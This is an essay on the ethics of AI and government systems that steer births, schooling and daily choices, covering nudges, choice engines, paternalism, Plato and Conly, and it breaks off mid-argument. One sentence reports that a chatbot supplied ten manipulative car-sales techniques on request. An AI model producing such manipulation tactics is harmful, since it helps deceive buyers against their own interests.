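# AI systems that direct reproduction, education and daily life: the case for and against management by benevolent machines

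## What it means for a machine to direct a life

Machine direction is the use of software, and lately of artificial intelligence (AI), to steer what people do about family, learning, health and other parts of daily life. Tokyo's metropolitan government already runs an app that suggests marriage partners to single residents, AI tutors select a pupil's next exercise, and phone apps for health coaching prompt users to go to bed. The ambition to run a society by computer is older. In 1962 Alexander Kharkevich, who directed an information research institute in Moscow, proposed a computer network to control the Soviet economy, and between 1971 and 1973 the Chilean government worked on a smaller scheme, Project Cybersyn. Those projects dealt with industry, but some writers now imagine systems that would manage whole populations for their own good.

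"Direction" covers any deliberate steering of a person's choices, from advice to legal orders. Whether it is justifiable depends on how forceful it is, whom it is meant to benefit, and what its designers consider a good life.

### A scale of direction

In 2007 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, published an "intervention ladder" for public health, ranging from doing nothing to removing choice. A similar scale for machines needs six steps: inform, recommend, set a default (the option a person gets without choosing), pay or charge, decide access, and compel.

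Suppose births have fallen in a city whose government runs an AI system with access to residents' tax, housing and health records. One resident is 29, rents a one-bedroom flat with her partner, and has not decided whether to have a child.

At the lowest step, the system informs her by sending the price of childcare in her district, the length of the waiting list, and a chart of how the chance of conceiving falls with age. All of this is true, but the choice of what to send already steers her a little, since the officials could just as well have sent a chart of what happens to mothers' earnings after a first birth.

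A recommendation adds a judgment about what someone should do. From a woman's salary, her lease and an old survey answer in which she said she wanted two children, the system calculates that the next eighteen months would be a good time to start having children, and tells her so. She can ignore the message. With a default, the system books her an appointment at a fertility clinic and puts her and her partner on the list for family housing, and both arrangements stand unless she cancels them.

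The city can also use money, paying a bonus for a birth or charging childless residents over 30 a little more tax. Real programmes use similar incentives. Lee (2024), in *Pronatalism gone wrong?*, an essay on policies to encourage births, describes a South Korean firm's offer to pay its workers $75,000 for each baby. Lee (2025), in *Towards an ethics of pronatalism in South Korea (and beyond)*, also describes child benefits, cash bonuses and dating events, and grants that many such incentives look morally harmless.

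Controlling access works differently, because she cannot pay to get around it. The system scores households, and the score determines who gets a two-bedroom flat or subsidised fertility treatment. If declaring an intention to have a child raises the score, she will soon learn to declare one. The strongest measure is compulsion, as when the city bans contraception or abortion. *Reproductive Autonomy in Public Policy* (Zerzan, 2025) discusses such bans alongside forced abortion, their counterpart in states that want fewer births.

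The steps roughly measure how hard an intervention is to refuse. A bonus worth two months' rent is harder to turn down for a couple in arrears than for a couple with savings. A higher step also doesn't always leave a person less free. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) criticises the Nuffield scheme for assuming that people have most autonomy when nobody intervenes, and proposes a two-sided ladder on which an intervention can increase or reduce autonomy. Autonomy here means governing one's own life by standards one has formed and can revise, which takes more than a list of options. Subsidised childcare is a payment, four steps up, but it may be what lets the 29-year-old decide at all. *Snakes and ladders* goes further and argues that policymakers who rely on the Nuffield ladder are likely to make poor decisions. Both criticisms are fair when the ladder is used to rank interventions as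 right or wrong, but it is still useful for describing how much pressure they apply.

The scale describes one kind of influence badly, the adjustment of preferences. Hickey, Rieder and Earl (2016), in *Population Engineering and the Fight against Climate Change*, place birth policies on a "coercion spectrum" and distinguish four types: enhancing choice, adjusting preferences, offering incentives, and coercion. Their examples of adjusting preferences include television. In the 1970s and 1980s the Mexican broadcaster Televisa made dramas that drew on psychological data about role models, and an Indian series in the same format, *Hum Log*, drew between 60 and 90 per cent of the viewing audience. These programmes showed sympathetic characters changing their minds about family size, and researchers found that viewers' ideals shifted, in many cases along with their use of family planning. Viewers'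 preferences changed while their options and the prices of those options stayed the same. By changing preferences in this way, a patient adviser at the second step of the scale could influence the 29-year-old more than a small bonus at the fourth.

### Paternalism

The usual complaint about all this is that it is paternalistic, and the word needs some care. Gerald Dworkin's analysis, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, gives three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z when:

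1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X acts without Y's consent;
3. X acts only because X believes Z will make Y better off, or otherwise serve Y's interests, values or good.

Each condition can fail separately. A list of childcare prices doesn't interfere with anything. If the resident asked the assistant to nag her about the clinic, she consented. And if the city pays its bonus to keep the schools full, it isn't paying for her good. The second condition, that she has not consented, is weaker than "against her will", because if she never learns that someone meant the clinic booking to steer her, she has neither agreed nor refused.

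Many nudges do not meet Dworkin's first condition for paternalism. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a change in how options appear that predictably shifts behaviour without removing an option or much altering its cost. They call their programme libertarian paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that "benevolence" would describe it about as well, since a warning label restricts nobody. But so much machine direction works through prompts and defaults that a definition that excluded them would miss most of the subject. It is therefore more useful to define paternalism broadly, as interfering with or steering a person, without that person's consent, for that person's own good.

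Two distinctions sort the cases. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him for long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and if he knows and still wants to cross, would let him. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to hold him back even then. In the city, a soft paternalist makes sure the resident has seen the chart about age and conception and then leaves her alone. (Writers on nudges often use the same pair of words differently, calling a measure soft when it puts little or no cost on a choice and hard when it puts a lot.)

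The other distinction is between means and ends. Means paternalism corrects the way people pursue goals they already have, as when the law makes someone who prefers safety to convenience wear a seatbelt. Ends paternalism overrules the goal, as when the law makes a motorcyclist who prefers the wind in his hair to safety wear a helmet. If the 29-year-old wants two children and keeps putting off the appointment, booking it for her is means paternalism. If she has said she wants no children, and the system keeps prompting her because parents report more meaning in their lives, the officials are practicing ends paternalism.

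The line between helping with a person's means and overriding her ends is easy to manipulate, because it depends on how broadly her ends are described. Any interference counts as help with the means if her end is "a good life", while even a reminder counts as interference with her ends if one of them is "to skip this appointment today". Whoever enters the goals in the system's database therefore has considerable influence over which kind of paternalism it practises.

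### When the beneficiary is somebody else

Most of what this city does to its resident fails the third condition, so it is not paternalism. The officials want pupils for the schools and workers to pay for pensions. They have a population aim, a goal for the whole population that may not benefit the person they steer. The resident will draw a pension herself, but whatever she gains from the policy comes from other people's children, because her own child changes the pension fund by an amount she could never notice. She and her partner, meanwhile, bear the pregnancy, the lost earnings and eighteen years of upkeep.

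Defenders of steering births often justify it by its benefits to other people. Hickey and colleagues define population engineering as the intentional manipulation of the size and structure of human populations, and they want to use it to lower birth rates and so limit climate change. Their case for the disputed measures rests on an externality, a cost that one person's choice imposes on others. They accept that people have a right to decide the size of their families, but argue that the costs to others limit this right and that it can't be a right against every influence. In *Why not coercive pronatalism?*, Räsänen and Smajdor (2025) consider compelling people to have children in order to raise birth rates. Many states conscript soldiers and few ethicists object, so anyone who accepts conscription in principle needs an argument, not just revulsion, to reject compelled births. The comparison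 can be resisted in several ways, for example because pregnancy happens inside the conscript's body. But it is the right kind of argument, because people ordinarily defend conscription without claiming that the army is good for the soldier.

Helping a person can also serve a goal for the population. For UNFPA's *State of World Population Report 2025* (2025), the United Nations Population Fund and the polling company YouGov surveyed some 14,000 adults in 14 countries, and about one in five did not expect to have the number of children they wanted. Economic barriers were the most common reason, at 39 per cent, according to UN News (2025). A childcare grant to someone who wants a second child and cannot afford one helps her have that child and raises the birth count. But according to the summary in the People's Archive of Rural India's *State of World Population 2025* (2025), 11 per cent of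 respondents expected fewer children than they wanted and 7 per cent expected more, and a system with a target for births would have no reason to help the 7 per cent have fewer.

Zerzan asks whether incentives help people realise their own goals or push them towards the state's. A practical test is how a system treats the resident who wants no child. If it existed for her sake rather than to raise the birth rate, it would help her find contraception instead of continuing to send her the chart.

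### What a benevolent manager would aim at

If the officials drop the birth target and tell the developers to do whatever is best for her, the developers need a way to measure what is best. Philosophers group theories of wellbeing, or what makes a life go well for the person living it, into three main families. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes the standard problems with each.

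The first theory, hedonism, defines wellbeing as the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, the manager should predict her moods over a lifetime and choose the course, with or without a child, that gives her the most pleasure on balance. A famous objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel, while leaving her unaware of the real world. Many people say they would refuse to plug in. Hedonists have replies, but a manager that pursued only pleasure would have no reason to tell her the truth when a falsehood pleased her as much.

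According to desire theories, by contrast, a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. Economists adopted them because pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices reveal a ranking of preferences. Developers who have records of clicks and purchases will be drawn to them for the same reason. But Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure and leaves the user with a strong craving for it each morning, which a free and unlimited supply satisfies. If we simply add up satisfied desires, the addict's life counts as going very well. A manager with that target could raise its score by giving people wants that are easy to satisfy.

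The natural repair is to count only what the resident would want if she knew the facts. A young man raised in a monastery may choose to stay because he cannot picture any other life, so his choice is weak evidence of what is good for him. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a desire theory counts only the satisfaction of desires a person actually has. If a system that claims to know better gives the resident something she would want if fully informed but does not want now, it satisfies no desire of hers. Anyone who says it still benefits her is relying on the third family of theories.

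Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If the manager's list of these goods included parenthood, the prompts would continue however often she declined. Critics call such theories elitist. But a list can also include autonomy, and then every intervention that takes a decision away from her makes her life worse in one respect by the manager's own standard.

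So three kind managers could treat the same woman in three different ways. None of the theories implies that a manager may act on it. A person can hold a very demanding view of the good life and also think that nobody may impose it on an adult, which on some readings was roughly Mill's position.

### What AI adds to administration

Officials did all of this with paper, mostly by category, with one benefit rate for every household that had a new baby and one leaflet for every school leaver. Personal data lets a system treat each resident separately. *AI-enhanced nudging in public policy* (2025) examines two ways to use it. AI can infer what a person prefers, which would let a nudge serve her ends more faithfully, and it can infer which techniques she is most susceptible to. The paper treats both as personalisation, but they are worth distinguishing, because knowing which techniques work on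 someone is as useful for overriding her ends as for serving them. The paper also warns that commercial successes will not simply carry over to government, where the effects are likely to be weaker and the consequences graver.

AI also adjusts continuously. A ministry that changes a child benefit waits years for the birth figures, while software can test two wordings of a message in the morning and drop one by the afternoon. But by then it can observe only whether a woman opened the message or kept her appointment. Whether her life went better will not be clear for decades, so the fast corrections are all based on these substitute measures.

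Unlike a leaflet, a language model lets a city ask a resident why she hesitates and respond to her particular worry, such as her job. This makes the advice better and the pressure harder to notice. A good caseworker could always do this, but only for a few dozen families. Once a city has the software, each additional conversation costs it very little, so nobody has to decide which residents should get that attention. Expense used to protect most people from close attention by the state, and no law automatically replaces that protection.

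Present uses, with and without AI, fall on the scale roughly as follows.

| Area | Present use | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Tokyo's matchmaking app suggests partners | Recommend |
| Family | South Korean cash bonuses reward births | Pay or charge |
| Learning | AI tutors line up a pupil's next exercise | Set a default |
| Learning | Attendance laws keep children in education | Compel |
| Daily activity | Government assistants answer questions about services | Inform |
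| Daily activity | Health coaches propose a walk or an earlier night | Recommend |
| Daily activity | Overdose-risk scores can affect whether American patients get a prescription | Decide access |

Writers fall into four camps on how far up this scale machines should go. Some want guidance that a person can always refuse. Sunstein (2026) argues in *Ethical Nudging* that concern for welfare and for autonomy often requires governments to nudge, and he has high hopes for "choice engines", systems that recommend options to fit a person's situation and preferences. Others would give planners real authority over citizens, because they think people who judge well should decide for people who judge badly. A third camp defends letting people make their own choices, even poor ones, and thinks a life loses something when somebody else makes the right choices for the person living it. The fourth camp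 objects more to the manager's position than to its decisions. Its members think people are wronged by living under a power that can interfere at will and that they cannot control, even if that power is kind and competent and never interferes.

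## The case for AI guidance that leaves the choice open

Cass Sunstein's choice engines build on tools that shoppers already use. A man who wants a laptop enters a budget of up to $1,200 and a minimum battery life of eight hours, and the software returns a few models that fit. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), Sunstein argued that AI versions of such tools could save people money or time, or protect their health or safety, and that people should remain largely free to choose something else. In *Brave New World?* (2025), he added that the law might authorise or require such systems. *Liberal AI* (2026) connects the proposal to John Stuart Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who both defended free choice partly because they believed the person choosing knows most.

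### What the chooser knows

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that even the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Society has only general presumptions, which may be false and, even when true, may not fit a particular person.

Hayek made a related point about economies in a 1945 essay. The knowledge a planner would need, such as which workshop has an idle machine this week, is scattered among millions of people, and much of it would be out of date before anyone could collect it. Prices convey some of this information instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin use less of it without having to know what caused the shortage.

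Both arguments hold even if people choose badly, as long as an outsider would choose worse. An outsider with a person's bank records and data on how a million similar people fared might not choose worse.

Sunstein's case also depends on how badly people choose for themselves. Some mistakes come from missing information. Few car buyers, for example, can convert miles per gallon into dollars per year. Others come from present bias, which is giving one's own future less weight than any reasonable discount rate would justify. The result is an internality, a harm that people do to their future selves. Sunstein cites a study by Gillingham and colleagues in which car buyers who received corrected fuel-economy figures treated a dollar of future fuel costs as worth only 16 to 39 cents off the purchase price.

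Sunstein acknowledges that the evidence on cars is mixed, since other researchers find that buyers respond strongly to petrol prices. He also acknowledges assuming that someone remains the same person over time, as most people do when they open a pension account. Someone who regarded next year's self as a different person would not be making a mistake by neglecting that self.

If people make mistakes, a government could put the same label on every product or charge every buyer the same tax. But these measures rest on general presumptions of the kind Mill distrusted, and several experiments show how they can fail.

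### Who responds to a label

Thunström (2019), in *Welfare effects of nudges*, asked 417 Americans to imagine a restaurant meal with a friend. They could have pasta with shrimp or with meatballs, at $12 each, and they knew that one dish had 500 calories and the other 1,000. Thunström arranged the survey so that each person's favourite was the 1,000-calorie dish. Some participants saw each dish's calorie count, some did not, and a third group could choose whether to see it. All then said how much extra they would pay for their favourite.

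The average premium was $6.10 without the calorie figures and $4.65 with them. It fell from $6.70 to $4.43 among people with high self-control over eating, but did not fall among people with low self-control, for whom it was $5.15 without the figures and $5.34 with them. People with low self-control were also somewhat more likely to expect the figures to make them feel bad. A calorie label could therefore make meals less enjoyable for the people it is meant for without changing what they eat.

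Nobody in this experiment ate anything, and the comparison for people with high self-control rests on 41 participants without the figures and 65 with them. Thunström's overall result also favoured the label, because the average person valued the information at 39 cents. The bad feelings may be brief too. *Facing it* used facial-expression coding on people who saw calorie information about popcorn, and found no effect on their emotions during the film clips that followed.

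A larger experiment with real drinks supports the same conclusion. In *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 2,619 people choose between 12-packs of sugary drinks and sugar-free substitutes at various prices. They then chose again, most of them with a nutrition facts label, a stop-sign warning or a graphic warning beside the drinks. About one in five received a pack they had chosen.

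On average, the labels cut what people would pay for the sugary pack by 43 cents. Allcott and colleagues estimated that poor nutrition knowledge and weak self-control made people overvalue the pack by $2.56, and that it imposed a further $1.22 of health costs on others, so the labels offset about 11 per cent of that total. The graphic warning's effect was almost three times smaller among people who said they "definitely" drank too many sugary drinks than among everyone else. The average participant would have paid about $1 to avoid a pack with that warning and $2 to get one with the nutrition facts.

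The labels seemed to work better on people who knew little about nutrition, although the difference was not statistically significant. Information may therefore help these people much more than those who already know what they should drink but choose something else. A choice engine that only informs and recommends may have the same weakness.

In a companion experiment, 1,267 car owners made hypothetical choices between leasing a car that does 23 miles per gallon and one that does 30. Fuel-economy labels moved them towards the efficient car by an average of $59 a year. The researchers then calculated the change in total surplus, which is roughly the benefits to buyers and sellers minus the harm to others. If everyone had responded by the average amount, the labels would have added $4.36 per car per year. Because people responded unevenly, the surplus was $4.43 lower than that, a net loss of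 7 cents.

The average response can even become irrelevant. If the government has already set an ideal tax on the harmful product, total sales are at the right level, and a label can do good only by changing who buys. In the researchers' model, the change in surplus is then

½ × (2 × Cov[δ, τ] + Var[τ]) × D′

Here δ is the amount by which a person's willingness to pay exceeds what the product is worth once harm to others is included, τ is the change the label makes to that person's willingness to pay, and D′ is the slope of demand, which is negative. The variance term, Var[τ], is never negative, so uneven responses always count against the label. The covariance term, Cov[δ, τ], counts in its favour only if it is negative, that is, if the label most strongly discourages the people who overvalue the product most. For drinks, the covariance was slightly positive at 0.13, the variance was 0.74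 and the slope was −0.14, which gives a loss of about 7 cents per purchase.

Allcott and colleagues warn that their exact figures are unlikely to hold outside their experiments, where people chose between two options with none of the distractions of a shop. They expect uneven responses to matter elsewhere too.

### Choosing whom to nudge

A system that could identify who overvalued what could be designed to make the covariance negative, which is the core of Sunstein's case for personalisation. The best evidence for it comes from home energy reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2019) reports a field experiment on these letters. According to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, the sample was 19,929 households in New York State,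 half of which received up to four letters over a winter. Recipients then chose between options such as a $10 cheque and a $9 cheque plus another year of letters. Their choices are better evidence than a guess about an unfamiliar service, because they had already been receiving the letters for months.

On average, recipients valued a second year of the letters at about $2.80. One in five would have given up at least $9 for it, but 34 per cent didn't want the letters even for free. The net benefit to society was 77 cents per household. The usual accounting overstates this almost fourfold because it leaves out the time and money people spend on saving gas and the discomfort they put up with.

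Allcott and Kessler then developed an algorithm to predict which households should get the letters, and estimated that using it would double the benefit. In their 2016 working paper, they concluded that letting people sign up would achieve little more than sending letters to everyone, because inertia would keep enrolment low. The doubling is a projection from one winter's data, not the result of a second trial, but it shows how much benefit a blanket policy can miss.

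Choosing whom to nudge can do less good than nudging everyone if the predictions are not accurate enough. Suppose a nudge makes 40 people out of 100 better off by 10 units each and the other 60 worse off by 4 each. Nudging everyone produces a net gain of 400 − 240 = 160. Now suppose a system decides whom to nudge, and classifies each person correctly with probability *a*. On average it nudges 40*a* of the people who benefit, for a gain of 400*a*, and mistakenly nudges 60(1 − *a*) of the people who are harmed, for a loss of 240(1 − *a*). The net gain is 640*a* − 240, which is more than 160 only if *a* exceeds 0.625. A system no more accurate than a coin toss would produce a net gain of 80, half as much as nudging everyone.

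That threshold assumes the system is equally good at recognising both groups. In practice, its designers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Overall accuracy is then a poor guide, as two imperfect systems show.

| Policy | Gainers nudged (of 40) | Losers nudged (of 60) | Classified correctly | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge everyone | 40 | 60 | 40% | 160 |
| Cautious system | 24 | 6 | 78% | 216 |
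| Generous system | 36 | 24 | 72% | 264 |
| Perfect system | 40 | 0 | 100% | 400 |

A designer who chose the most accurate system would do less good than one who chose the generous system. The generous system makes more mistakes, but missing someone who would have gained is a loss of 10 units, while bothering someone who would not have gained is a loss of only 4.

The threshold also depends on how easily people can refuse. If half of the people the nudge would make worse off notice it and opt out at no cost, nudging everyone yields 280, and the personal system has to be right about 77 per cent of the time to do better. Sunstein wants both personalisation and freedom of choice. They are compatible, but each makes the other less necessary, so the case for collecting people's data is weaker where they can easily refuse and do.

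Behaviour is the easiest thing for a system to record and learn from. But a system that sent calorie labels to the people who responded to them most would, on Thunström's figures, send them to people with good self-control. Allcott and Kessler avoided this problem by asking recipients what the letters were worth to them. That is slower and more expensive than recording behaviour, and nobody could do it for every choice in a person's life.

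Using personal information does not guarantee a better-targeted nudge either. One label in the car experiment showed fuel costs calculated from each participant's own mileage and petrol price. Allcott and colleagues could not statistically distinguish its effects from those of the generic labels, although with five groups in a sample of that size they could have missed a modest advantage.

Hayek would also have doubted AI guidance because some of what matters to a choice is never recorded. *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of Sunstein's book *On Liberalism*, argues that Sunstein's behavioural economics is in tension with his acceptance of Hayek's point. Sunstein's best reply is that a choice engine can ask people what they care about. They can then mention anything missing from the data, or ignore the recommendation.

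### How hard to push

In *Ethical Nudging*, Sunstein argues that free people have reason to accept being steered, partly because it saves them attention. Nobody has time to research every decision, and a good default on a pension leaves people free to think about what they care about more. Steering of this sort can serve autonomy and need not insult anyone's dignity. He proposes to judge nudges by welfare, autonomy and dignity, and thinks the ones that deserve support promote at least one of these and undermine none.

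Choice engines can steer people with different degrees of force, as Sunstein illustrates with retirement savings. An engine that only lists suitable plans may not be paternalistic at all. Beyond that, he distinguishes mild, moderate and high degrees of paternalism. He does not define the mild degree, but enrolling an employee in a sensible fund that she can leave with one click would fit. A moderately paternalistic engine puts obstacles in front of some choices, such as plans with high fees. It might make her confirm her choice or click several times. Sunstein calls these obstacles "light patterns", in contrast to the "dark patterns" that websites use to trap customers. A highly paternalistic engine forbids every plan except the one it rates best for her, or makes the others extremely hard to get.

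Only the lower grades of intervention leave the choice open in any useful sense, and the evidence on labels creates pressure to use higher ones. If information helps people with weak self-control the least, a government that cares about their welfare will be tempted to add obstacles, and then bans. Sunstein does not rule this out, because he treats freedom of choice as a presumption that can be overridden by strong evidence of large internalities, the costs people impose on their future selves.

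His main example is fuel-economy standards for cars. Economists usually prefer a carbon tax, because it cuts emissions at a fraction of the cost. But the US Department of Transportation under President Obama estimated the total benefits of its standards at $633 billion over fifteen years, 84 per cent of it from drivers' savings on fuel. A carbon tax gets no credit for such savings. So if buyers mistakenly neglect fuel costs, the standards may be better than the tax.

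If buyers instead knew about the fuel costs and preferred a faster or safer car, most of the $633 billion is not a benefit that justifies overruling them. The case for overruling them depends on whether they made a mistake, and Mill thought outsiders were likely to misjudge that. Sunstein also says that evidence of a mistake is needed. He suggests that choice engines might be a less crude alternative to mandates, because they can help a buyer who overlooked the fuel bill without interfering with one who didn't.

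The case for leaving the choice open is more complicated when a choice harms others. Sunstein would allow an engine to count that harm, for instance by adding $100 to a car's cost for each ton of carbon it will emit. The engine could do this by default or only on request, and it could show the ranking both with and without the adjustment. He also says that engines might require consumers to take account of such harm.

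Showing both rankings matters a great deal when the subject is family life. The city with falling births might give its 29-year-old resident a choice engine whose designers count each new taxpayer as a benefit to others. If she sees only "best for you: a child within two years", she cannot tell whether the advice is meant to help her or the pension fund. Showing her one ranking based on her own interests and another that includes everybody else's would let her see what the city wants and decide how much that matters to her. The system would still steer her, but its designers would no longer be presenting a population goal as concern for her welfare.

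### Bad engines, and bad owners

Sunstein is optimistic about choice engines, but he concedes that they can go wrong. An engine that uses only a person's age and income will repeat the errors of blanket policies. Language models show some human biases and may have others that nobody has identified. The designers may also be ill-informed, or may want the customer's money. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car. It gave him ten techniques, including showing the buyer an even more expensive car first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the price, along with some remarks about ethics. In *Liberal AI* he writes that illiberal AI already exists. By contrast, Brendan McCord, in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, thinks the greatest danger arises when choice engines work well.

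The safeguards Sunstein proposes come mostly from consumer law. He wants governments to update protections against deception and manipulation to cover AI. He would also consider restricting hidden fees and options that are clearly worse than another on offer. He leaves open whether designers should count as fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act in the client's interest. These rules are better suited to restraining a pension provider that steers savers into its own costly funds than a government department that wants more births, because the department charges no fee and may sincerely believe it is helping.

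A government's AI nudges may also work less well than a retailer's and do more damage when they fail, as *AI-enhanced nudging in public policy* warns. A retailer only wants a sale and learns within minutes whether a recommendation led to one, but a pensions ministry gets no such quick signal. A bad pension default can also leave someone poor at 70, which is far worse than an evening wasted on a bad film recommendation.

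In the example of the 100 people, the accuracy the personal system needs depends on how much harm a wrong nudge does. If each person wrongly nudged loses 4 units, the system does more good than harm as long as its accuracy is above 37.5 per cent. Raising that loss to 10 units raises the threshold to 60 per cent.

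## The case for planners with authority over citizens

The freedom to refuse advice matters most when the adviser is often wrong. If the adviser were almost never wrong, most refusals would leave people worse off. Some philosophers have concluded that those who know better should have authority over those who don't.

### Plato's planned city

In Book V of Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, the main speaker, Socrates, explains how rulers should arrange births among the guardians, the class that governs and defends the city (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930). His friend Glaucon tells him that he breeds his hunting dogs from the best animals in their prime, and expects the stock to decline otherwise. Socrates thinks the same holds for people.

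In Plato's *Republic*, the rulers decide how many marriages to hold, allowing for wars and disease, to keep the city from becoming too big or too small. The guardians draw lots for partners at festivals, but the rulers secretly rig the draw so that the best men sleep with the best women as often as possible, and a man who does badly blames his luck. Young men who excel in war get more chances to sleep with women, both as a reward and as a pretext for having them father more children. Officials take the babies to a common nursery, where mothers come to breastfeed without learning which child is theirs. The officials secretly dispose of the children of inferior parents and any born with defects. Scholars disagree about whether Plato meant that they would leave these children to die.

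The rulers also direct schooling and work. Each citizen does the one job that suits their nature, so women with the right abilities govern and fight alongside men. Future rulers study mathematics for ten years and philosophical argument for five, then spend fifteen in lower offices. They begin to rule at fifty, when the best of them understand what goodness is.

Plato compares ruling to medicine. A sick man doesn't put his treatment to a vote, and Socrates classes the rulers' lies with drugs, which only someone with a doctor's skill should prescribe. To keep rulers from looking after themselves, Plato forbids his guardians to own houses or land or to know who their own children are, so they have no private fortune or family to favour. He hopes they will all rejoice and grieve at the same events.

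Most of this serves an aim for the population and is not paternalism, since the man who loses the rigged lottery gains nothing by losing. Plato also expects the guardians to quarrel if they find out how the lottery works, so only the rulers may know. Even in a city with ideal rulers, then, he does not expect well-educated people to accept the scheme once they understand it.

### Forcing people to get what they want

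Modern defenders of compulsion don't have to claim, as Plato did, to know what a good life is. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly argues that people generally know their goals but are bad at achieving them. If the man beside her were about to drink antifreeze, thinking it was a sports drink, and wouldn't listen to her, she would grab his arm. She thinks many ordinary situations are essentially the same.

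Smoking is Conly's main example. Most smokers probably wish they had never started, yet after years of warnings and high prices, about 20 per cent of American adults still smoked when she wrote. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, limit restaurant portions and personal debt, and raise compulsory savings. She objects to nudges because they manipulate people instead of reasoning with them, and still leave people free to ruin their health.

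The usual objection is that coercion treats adults as incompetent. Conly answers that it isn't disrespectful to judge someone's abilities accurately and act on that judgment. She also doubts that anyone can draw a principled line around acceptable paternalism. Most people accept laws on seatbelts and prescription drugs. Philosophers have tried to distinguish such laws from unacceptable paternalism by asking whether the person is informed, competent or acting voluntarily, but all of these come in degrees. A motorcyclist may know the accident statistics and still have no vivid idea of life with a brain injury. Conly concludes that only weighing benefits against drawbacks can separate good paternalism from bad.

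Sunstein reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books and set out Conly's four conditions for a ban. It must prevent something that works against people's long-term goals, as they themselves judge them, so a man who loves collecting stamps could keep doing so. It must work in practice. Its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, including the frustration of losing a choice. And it must do better than the alternatives, so if an educational campaign would achieve as much with fewer drawbacks, Conly prefers the campaign. On these grounds she supports New York's ban on trans fats, but she is unsure about stopping people from buying soda with food stamps, because the gain in health may be small and people enjoy soda.

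Sunstein agrees with Conly that people make serious mistakes, but he thinks that weighing all the benefits and harms will usually favour leaving the choice open. A ban treats people alike even though they differ. Someone who eats a lot may have weak willpower or may love food. Someone who keeps putting off a diet may care more about good meals than about losing weight, in which case officials who believe they are correcting her means are overruling her ends. Officials also make the mistakes that Conly attributes to everyone else, and people who are free to refuse can escape the consequences of those mistakes. A ban on cigarettes would also create a black market. Sunstein still accepts some mandates, and in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* he gives the example of compulsory seatbelts.

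Conly could accept all these points as drawbacks and still ban cigarettes. Gerald Dworkin's review of her book *Against Autonomy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises more fundamental objections. Conly's examples mostly concern health, and Dworkin lists people who value something else more, including cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility. He also asks what happens to those who break the law. It seems wrong to punish people for being imprudent, and Conly would rather target producers than smokers. But then a cigarette manufacturer would go to prison for selling people something they want, on the grounds that his customers make poor decisions.

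Experts can also mistake a social norm for a personal goal. Conly suggests that smaller portions would help people match the popular standard of attractiveness. Denbow (2014), in *Against autonomy*, another review of the book, objects that the standard itself may be the problem, and that societies have often used expertise to keep marginalised people subordinate. The objection is serious because Conly's defence of coercion depends on officials identifying people's goals correctly.

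Conly's argument would also give little support to a government that wants more births. If the city's 29-year-old resident doesn't want a child, forcing her to have one fails the argument's first condition. If she wants two and keeps postponing, the first condition may hold, but compelled pregnancy would burden her far more than childcare or a reminder would.

### Promoting good lives without force

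Perfectionists claim to know more about the good life than Conly does, but they are less willing to force it on anyone. They start from something like an objective list of goods and hold that a state may promote them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) contrasts this with state neutrality, the principle that governments shouldn't base policy on ideas of the good life that reasonable people dispute.

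Neutralists think that a government disrespects citizens when it favours an ideal they reject. Perfectionists answer that people can change their minds, and that officials who give honest reasons for subsidising opera treat its opponents as capable of following an argument. The liberal perfectionist Joseph Raz added that strict neutrality would endanger many valued parts of a culture, because they need political support to survive.

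Raz considered autonomy central to a good life, but valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile. According to *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz*, an essay in *The Review of Politics*, he thought the law could discourage victimless immorality but should not make it a crime, partly because prison takes away nearly all of a person's choices, including good ones, to stop a single bad one.

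Joseph Chan's Confucian perfectionism supports liberal democratic institutions, although it might look closer to Plato because the Confucian idea of a good life counts a readiness to defer to authority among its virtues (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Confucian Perfectionism*). Chan expects officials to defend Confucian values with reasons that people who aren't Confucians could accept. He calls this approach moderate perfectionism. Franz Mang's *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism* notes that its supporters do not want to force citizens to live in any particular way.

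Mang doubts that Chan's method leaves a state many distinctively Confucian values to promote. Nearly everyone agrees that deep personal relationships make a life better, so a government may act on that judgment. But filial piety, the Confucian virtue of devotion to one's parents, is hard to defend to someone who doesn't already accept Confucian ethics. By the same reasoning, the city could fund parental leave because close families are good for most people, but it couldn't tell its resident that she owes her parents a grandchild.

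### When parents pay and others benefit

One argument for giving planners authority over births is that parents who weigh only their own gains and losses may have fewer children than would be best for everyone. Parents bear most of the cost of raising a child, while other people gain from the child's future taxes and sometimes from the child's ideas. This argument does not require planners to know what is good for parents.

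Suppose another child would bring a couple a benefit *b* at a cost *c*, and would bring other people a net benefit *e*. The couple will have the child if *b* > *c*, but people as a whole gain whenever *b* + *e* > *c*. Say *b* is 100 and *e* is 30. A couple whose cost is 110 will decide against a child, although having one would produce an overall gain of 20. A couple whose cost is 150 will also decide against a child, rightly, because having one would produce an overall loss of 20.

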